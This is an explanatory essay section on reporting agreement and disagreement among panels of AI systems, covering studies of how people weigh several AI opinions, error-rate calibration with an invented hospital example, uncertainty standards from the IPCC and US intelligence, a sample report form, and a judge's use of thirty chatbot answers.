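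The reasons that systems give for changing their answers are of limited use in judging whether a change was an improvement. Hu trained a program to tell harmful changes from helpful ones by reading a model's written explanations, and it did no better than chance. A more promising approach is to have each system state in advance what evidence would justify a change. In a preliminary test with one model, about 37% of 76 harmful changes broke the model's own stated condition, though this figure depends on an AI's judgment of which ones did. The nurse can use this approach without relying on the explanations. If system A said that only an official warning would justify changing its answer, and it then changed its answer, she can check whether the combined evidence contained one.

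## How should agreement and disagreement be reported to decision-makers?

A report on a panel's answer should show how each system voted on its own, how often that vote pattern was wrong on similar questions, and how many separate sources the systems used. A vote count alone is not enough, because people tend to follow unanimous AI advisers even when the advisers are wrong, and to discount the majority when the advisers split.

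### How people read several AI opinions

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested this with 348 Japanese-speaking online workers. Each participant read 50 short profiles and made one kind of prediction: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. They answered, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that sort cases by a series of questions, and each was right on 35 of the 50 cases. GPT-4o wrote the explanations of their predictions. The experiment therefore shows how people react to several AI opinions, but not how they use several chatbots.

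When participants had first disagreed with the majority of five advisers, the vote pattern strongly affected how often they switched to its answer:

| Vote | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4-1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3-2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Some of this is sensible, since a wide margin is usually better evidence than a narrow one. But participants also gave up correct answers. In the income task, participants who started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when the three advisers were unanimously wrong, but 60% of the time when one adviser dissented. The other two tasks showed the same pattern (42% against 75%, and 32% against 65%).

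Dissent also made people less likely to accept correct advice. In the income task, participants who started out wrong switched to the right answer 90% of the time when the advisers unanimously supported it, and 46% of the time when only a majority did. A dissenting adviser made people rely less on the majority whether or not the majority was right, so dissent did not help them tell good advice from bad.

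With three advisers instead of one, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% in the income task and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% in the dating task, but there was no clear difference in the reoffending task. Five advisers did not clearly improve accuracy over one in any task. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion caused by 3-2 splits. After such a split, accuracy did not improve, and confidence in the income task fell from 3.8 to 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

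The weakness of the advice may be a better explanation. Even if the advisers had erred independently, a 3-2 majority would have been right only 70% of the time. Participants were right 64% of the time before they saw any advice, so they had little to gain by following the majority. Each group also had only about 30 people, so the results don't establish that five advisers are worse than three.

Participants reported little pressure from the advisers, with average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 out of 6. Giving three advisers human faces, names and a conversational style made no clear difference to accuracy or to how often people followed them. Designers worried about undue influence should probably focus more on how a product shows the votes than on how human its advisers look.

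An earlier series of experiments shows why a second opinion may not improve decisions. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI model that was right on 15 of them. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another person's judgment. Even when that person usually agreed with the AI, these participants accepted about 12 percentage points fewer of the AI's wrong answers than participants who saw only the AI's judgment, but they also rejected about 6 points more of its right ones.

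The second effect can cancel the first, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. In 100 reviews, participants with a second opinion would catch 3 more of the AI's 25 errors but also reject between 4 and 5 more of its 75 right answers. Lu and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy. If the two effects stayed the same size, a second opinion would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about two thirds of the time.

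In a second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the same second opinions came from another AI model. The label made no significant difference. But the opinions still came from people, and a real second model might make different mistakes.

The third experiment, with 336 people, showed the second opinion only on request. Just over a third of those who had the option ever used it. The 31 people who requested opinions that usually agreed with the AI accepted 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for similar people without the option, and they did not reject significantly more right answers. The result is promising, but it comes from a small group who chose to ask. The low use also shows that if a panel's separate answers are behind a button, most people may never see them.

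### Counting one source several times

People also tend to count repeated information as new. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers produced independent estimates. In one round the true number was 10,000, and the computers' estimates were 2,543, 10,780, 6,898 and 8,708, which average 7,232.

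One group saw those four numbers. The other saw the first computer's estimate, 2,543, and the averages of that estimate with each of the other three, which were 6,662, 4,721 and 5,626. Both groups had the same information, because anyone could work backwards from the averages to the original numbers. But the low first estimate affected all four numbers the second group saw. The median answer was 7,232 in the first group and 6,200 in the second. Someone who averaged the second group's four numbers without correcting for this would have answered 4,888.

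The groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten rounds, although participants knew how the messages were made and had passed a quiz on it. Most people in the second group either corrected for the repetition fully or ignored it almost completely. Double-counting cost about €2.70 per person, nearly half of what participants typically earned for accuracy. Tripling the payments made people spend longer on the task but didn't reduce the error.

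Difficulty with arithmetic was not the main cause. The bias disappeared with only two computers and one averaged message. It returned when Enke and Zimmermann kept two computers but added messages, without making the calculation harder. In another version, participants alternated between independent and overlapping messages and were instructed to watch which kind they were getting. This cut the measured bias by almost half.

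Asking several people to decide together may not help much either. *Too Good to Be True – Individual and Collective Decision-Making with Misleading Signals* (Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas, 2026) studied a task in which too much evidence pointing the same way could be a sign that it was misleading. According to the 2020 analysis plan, participants chose between red and blue, either alone or in groups of three. They did poorly overall, and groups were about as accurate as individuals.

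A person who reads five AI answers is in a harder position than these participants, because nobody has told them which answers share a source. The experiments suggest putting the number of original sources next to the number of votes. A label such as "Five systems, one source" would show the repetition that five separate summaries with five links hide. Nobody seems to have tested this wording with AI panels.

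### From a vote pattern to a probability

An organization that uses a panel regularly can measure what each vote pattern is worth. It gives the panel questions that resemble its real ones and have known answers, then counts the errors separately for each pattern. Suppose the nurse's hospital does this with 180 past questions about drug pairs that its pharmacists have already settled. The figures here are invented:

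| Vote | Questions | Majority wrong | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | 80 | 8 | 10% | 4% to 19% |
| 4-1 | 60 | 15 | 25% | 15% to 38% |
| 3-2 | 40 | 14 | 35% | 21% to 52% |

The best estimate is that a unanimous verdict has a 90% chance of being right. The Clopper-Pearson interval for its error rate, which shows how far chance could have distorted that estimate, runs from 4.4% to 18.8%. If the true error rate were 4.4%, a test would turn up eight or more errors only 2.5% of the time. If it were 18.8%, a test would turn up eight or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Chen used the same method for questions that every model gets wrong. In a test of 15 models on 200 MMLU-Pro questions, all 15 missed the same six, a rate of 3% with an interval from 1.1% to 6.4%.

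More questions narrow the interval. With 80 errors in 800 unanimous verdicts, it would run from about 8% to 12%. Even zero errors in 80 unanimous verdicts would be compatible with an error rate of up to 4.5%. In the hospital's table, the intervals for 4-1 and 3-2 votes overlap so much that the test doesn't show which pattern is more reliable. The hospital could combine them into one category, "split", until it has more data.

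The interval covers only the chance variation in which test questions were drawn. It is reliable only if those questions are a representative sample of the ones the panel will get, and they may not be for several reasons.

The error rate of unanimous verdicts may change if the hospital's real questions contain a different mix of dangerous and safe pairs than its test did. Suppose the test contained 90 dangerous pairs and 90 safe ones. The panel voted 5-0 that a pair was dangerous for 36 of the dangerous pairs and 4 of the safe ones, so 10% of these verdicts were wrong. Now suppose that only 100 of the next 1,000 pairs are dangerous. If the panel performs as it did before on each kind of pair, it will unanimously call 40 dangerous pairs and 40 safe ones dangerous, so half of those verdicts will be wrong. The error rate for unanimous verdicts of "not dangerous" will fall from 10% to about 1%.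 A hospital can avoid this problem by testing the panel on a random sample of its real questions, or by recalculating the error rates for its own mix.

A new subject can change the error rate just as much. In *LLMs as a Jury*, unanimous answers were far more reliable on competition mathematics than on broad knowledge questions. An error rate measured on questions about common drugs may therefore be far too low for questions about a drug that came on the market last month.

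New model versions are a third problem. An update can make one system more accurate while making its remaining errors more like those of the others. A vendor may also switch two products to the same underlying model. The hospital should record the version of every system and repeat the test after a change. But a small repeat test won't detect a small improvement. If errors fell from eight to four in 80 unanimous verdicts, chance could easily account for the difference.

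Finally, the models may have been trained on a published test, which would make them score higher on it than on new questions. Questions about the same drug are also not independent, so a test with many of them makes the interval too narrow. The hospital's own records are a better source of questions than a public benchmark, as long as someone has verified the answers.

### When to check an answer

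A tested error rate also gives a rule for deciding which answers a person should review. Checking is worthwhile if

$$\text{chance of error} \times \text{cost of an error} > \text{cost of checking}$$

Suppose a pharmacist's check costs $15 and catches every error, and a wrong answer costs $100 on average because someone has to call the patient and change a prescription. Checking then pays if the chance of error is above 15%. Based on its table, the hospital should check all the answers with split votes and accept the unanimous ones. In the test, that would have meant reviewing 100 of the 180 answers and finding 29 of the 37 errors. Accepting the unanimous answers is not a very secure choice, because the interval for their error rate runs up to 19%, above the threshold.

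If an error could put a patient in the hospital at a cost of $20,000, the threshold falls below 0.1%. No vote pattern in the table comes close to that, so the pharmacist has to check everything and can use the votes only to decide the order, starting with the split votes. Proving that an error rate is below 0.1% would take thousands of unanimous verdicts without a mistake. For the most serious decisions, agreement between AI systems is very unlikely to replace a check.

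The two kinds of error also do different amounts of harm. A wrong verdict of "not dangerous" can injure a patient, while a wrong verdict of "dangerous" may only lead to a different drug. The hospital should therefore apply the rule to each verdict separately, using that verdict's error rate and the harm an error would do. If a check finds only some of the errors, the hospital should multiply the left side of the rule by the share the check finds.

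### Two standards for reporting uncertainty

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have long had to explain expert agreement and uncertainty to decision-makers. Their official standards separate things that a vote count combines.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, set out its approach to reporting uncertainty in a 2010 guidance note for its Fifth Assessment Report. Report writers rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement separately, as low, medium or high. They use the two ratings to assign a level of confidence, from very low to very high. If the evidence is good enough, they can also state a probability. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should give only the two ratings.

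This separation suits an AI panel well. If all five of the nurse's systems rely on one web page, the evidence is limited, but high agreement would make the answer look strong if only the vote count were reported. If three of them overlook a clear warning in the official product information, low agreement would make the answer look doubtful even though the evidence is robust.

The IPCC's next step, raising confidence when there is agreement, is riskier for AI systems. IPCC experts judge agreement across observations, theory and models, and they know a great deal about how these depend on one another. A user who counts how many of five chatbots agree knows much less about how the chatbots depend on one another. Agreement among AI systems should raise confidence only as much as tests on questions with known answers justify. The note also warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become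 overconfident in it, and suggests that experts write down their own assessments before discussing them. Saving each AI system's first answer is the same precaution.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the US director of national intelligence issued in 2015, separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen. Confidence is how good the basis for that judgment is, including the quality of the sources. The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Analysts must also explain what causes their uncertainty and, where appropriate, say which developments would change it.

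A report on the nurse's panel might say: "There is about a 90% chance that the drugs do not interact dangerously. Confidence in this estimate is low because it comes from 80 test questions, none of which involved a drug this new." A reader who saw only the 90% would not learn that the test may not apply to this drug, while one who saw only "low confidence" might think the systems were nearly undecided.

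Both standards attach percentages to words, but not the same ones:

| Term | IPCC | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90% to 100% | 80% to 95% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% | 55% to 80% |
| Unlikely | 0% to 33% | 20% to 45% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% | 5% to 20% |

An outcome with a 60% chance is "likely" under the directive but "about as likely as not" under the IPCC's scale. A report on an AI panel should therefore give a number next to any such term, especially as the systems may have used "likely" to mean different probabilities.

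A panel report can use both the IPCC's separation, which is better for explaining where an answer comes from, and the directive's, which is better for stating how far to trust a number. Neither was written for AI systems, and neither includes a method for measuring how much two systems' errors overlap.

### How much of the panel to show

Sasahara and colleagues propose comparing three ways to present a panel's verdicts. A product can show each verdict separately. It can show the verdicts alongside the vote margin and an estimate of how likely the majority is to be right. Or it can give one reconciled answer with an estimate of confidence, say that the answer combines several verdicts, and let the user open the full panel. In each case, the product would explain that even good, independent advisers often disagree. They have not yet run the experiments, which would measure how accurate people's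 decisions are, how well their trust matches the evidence, and how much effort they need to make sense of the answers.

Showing users only the verdicts leaves them to work out what a 5-0 or 3-2 vote means, and participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment often gave up correct answers when a panel was unanimous. Adding a tested error rate supplies the missing information, but the number can still mislead if it comes from a different kind of question, or if the product simply turns a 4-1 vote into "80% confidence".

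A single reconciled answer takes the least effort to read, but many people may look no further. In Lu and colleagues' third experiment, most participants who could request a second opinion never did. Designers should therefore assume that most users won't see anything a product puts behind a button.

Verdicts with a margin and a tested error rate are probably best for someone who makes a few important decisions, such as a pharmacist or a judge. A reconciled answer makes more sense for many routine questions, if the product shows important disagreement on the first screen. On questions of values, no report should present the majority view as the correct one. Sasahara and colleagues add that people should have a say in which questions count as having a correct answer, because they see that choice as a matter of governance.

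They make one firm exception to reconciliation, which is that a warning should stay visible if a minority of the panel identifies a potentially serious risk. The reason follows from the review rule. Suppose four systems tell the nurse that two drugs are safe together, and the fifth warns of heart failure in patients with kidney disease. Even if such lone warnings are right only 5% of the time, ignoring one has an expected cost of $1,000 when a missed problem costs $20,000, far more than the $15 cost of a check.

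If a product displayed every dissent this way, people would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Five independent systems that are each right 80% of the time will disagree on about two thirds of questions. Lu and colleagues' results also suggest that routine disagreement makes people reject good answers. A reasonable compromise is to keep a warning on the first screen if it names a specific serious harm and cites a source that someone can check, and to put other dissents in the full record. Designers should decide what counts as serious before seeing how the panel votes.

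### A short report form

Seven entries are enough for most panel reports. The table shows them for two invented cases. In the first, five systems agree about drugs A and B. The second is the earlier 3-2 split over a new safety notice, here involving drugs C and D.

| Entry | Unanimous case | Split case |
|---|---|---|
| Question and date | Can drugs A and B together cause death or a hospital stay in adults at normal doses? Asked December 1, 2026 | The same question about drugs C and D. Asked December 1, 2026 |
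| Systems | Five systems from four companies, versions on file, all with web search | The same five |
| Separate votes | 5-0 for "no". All five cite one review article | 3-2 for "no". The majority cites product information from 2019, the minority a safety notice from 2026 |
| Tested error rate | 8 of 80 unanimous verdicts wrong on this hospital's past questions (10%, interval 4% to 19%) | 14 of 40 such majorities wrong (35%, interval 21% to 52%) |
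| Likely cause of any split | No split | Sources from different dates |
| Strongest dissent | No system dissented. Asked for the best case against its answer, one cited a report of severe bleeding in a patient with kidney disease | The safety notice describes several cases of severe bleeding |
| What would settle it | The current product information for both drugs | The regulator's website, which shows whether the notice is genuine and still in force |
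| **Misleading version** | "All five leading AI systems confirm that A and B are safe together (100% agreement)." | "AI experts are divided on C and D, with a 60% chance that they are safe." |

The misleading version of the unanimous case contains no invented votes, but it presents agreement as certainty and omits that all five systems used the same article. It also answers a narrow question about death and hospital stays with the word "safe", which covers milder reactions and patients the question left out. A nurse who read it would have little reason to check the product information.

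In the split case, the misleading version presents three votes out of five as a 60% probability, and a difference between search results as a dispute between experts. The systems found documents from different years, and a newer safety notice may well replace the older information. The nurse should not use the 65% accuracy of past 3-2 majorities as her estimate either, because that figure is an average over all kinds of 3-2 votes, and she knows that in this one the systems found documents from different years. She should treat the notice as a serious warning and check it before anyone gives the patient both drugs.

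The form has room for the results of earlier checks. If the nurse asked the reverse question or repeated the original one and a system contradicted itself, she should record that under "separate votes". If she gave all the systems the same documents and they changed their answers, she should record the votes from before and after. If nobody has tested the panel on similar questions, the fourth entry should read "not tested". The systems' own confidence scores should not go there, because they may have little to do with how often the systems are right.

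Filling in seven entries takes longer than reading a vote. A hospital can fill in the date, the versions, the votes and the error rate automatically, but a person has to confirm why the systems disagreed and open the sources. When an error would do little harm, the question, the vote and the tested error rate are probably enough.

### A judge and thirty AI answers

US appeals judge Kevin Newsom gave a public example of interpreting variation between AI models in *United States v. Deleon* (2024). Joseph Deleon had robbed a store by pointing a gun at the cashier, whom he never touched. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. The court upheld the longer sentence because its earlier decisions had applied the phrase to victims held at gunpoint.

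Newsom wrote a concurrence, a separate opinion agreeing with the result, about whether AI models could help courts find the ordinary meaning of a phrase that dictionaries don't define as a unit. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained". The thirty answers varied in wording, length and detail, but they shared the idea that restraint involves physical force or some kind of device or barrier.

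The variation worried him at first, but he came to find it reassuring, because many ordinary people asked what the phrase means would also use different words for much the same idea. He proposed the models only as a supplement to dictionaries and other traditional tools, and he did not let them decide the case.

His procedure was better than asking one model once because it could reveal variation within each model and between models. He also reported the question and the answers, so readers could judge how similar the answers were.

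His reading of the variation is harder to accept. The models' wording would vary by chance even if the definition they kept paraphrasing was wrong. The thirty answers came from three models that had learned from much of the same text, so their common core is closer to three overlapping opinions than to the views of thirty people with separate experiences of the language. It may still be a good guide to how people use the phrase, because that text contains a lot of ordinary writing, but neither the agreement nor the small differences between the answers can show how good.

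On the report form, the entry for separate votes would describe thirty answers with one shared core, from three models, and the entry for the tested error rate would be "not tested". To fill in the error rate, researchers could test the models on many phrases whose ordinary meaning surveys have already measured. A survey would also settle the question in Deleon's case, if it asked people whether a cashier held at gunpoint but never touched was "physically restrained". Newsom asked the models a more general question, so even thirty identical definitions would have left the judges to decide whether threatening the cashier with a gun counted as physical restraint.
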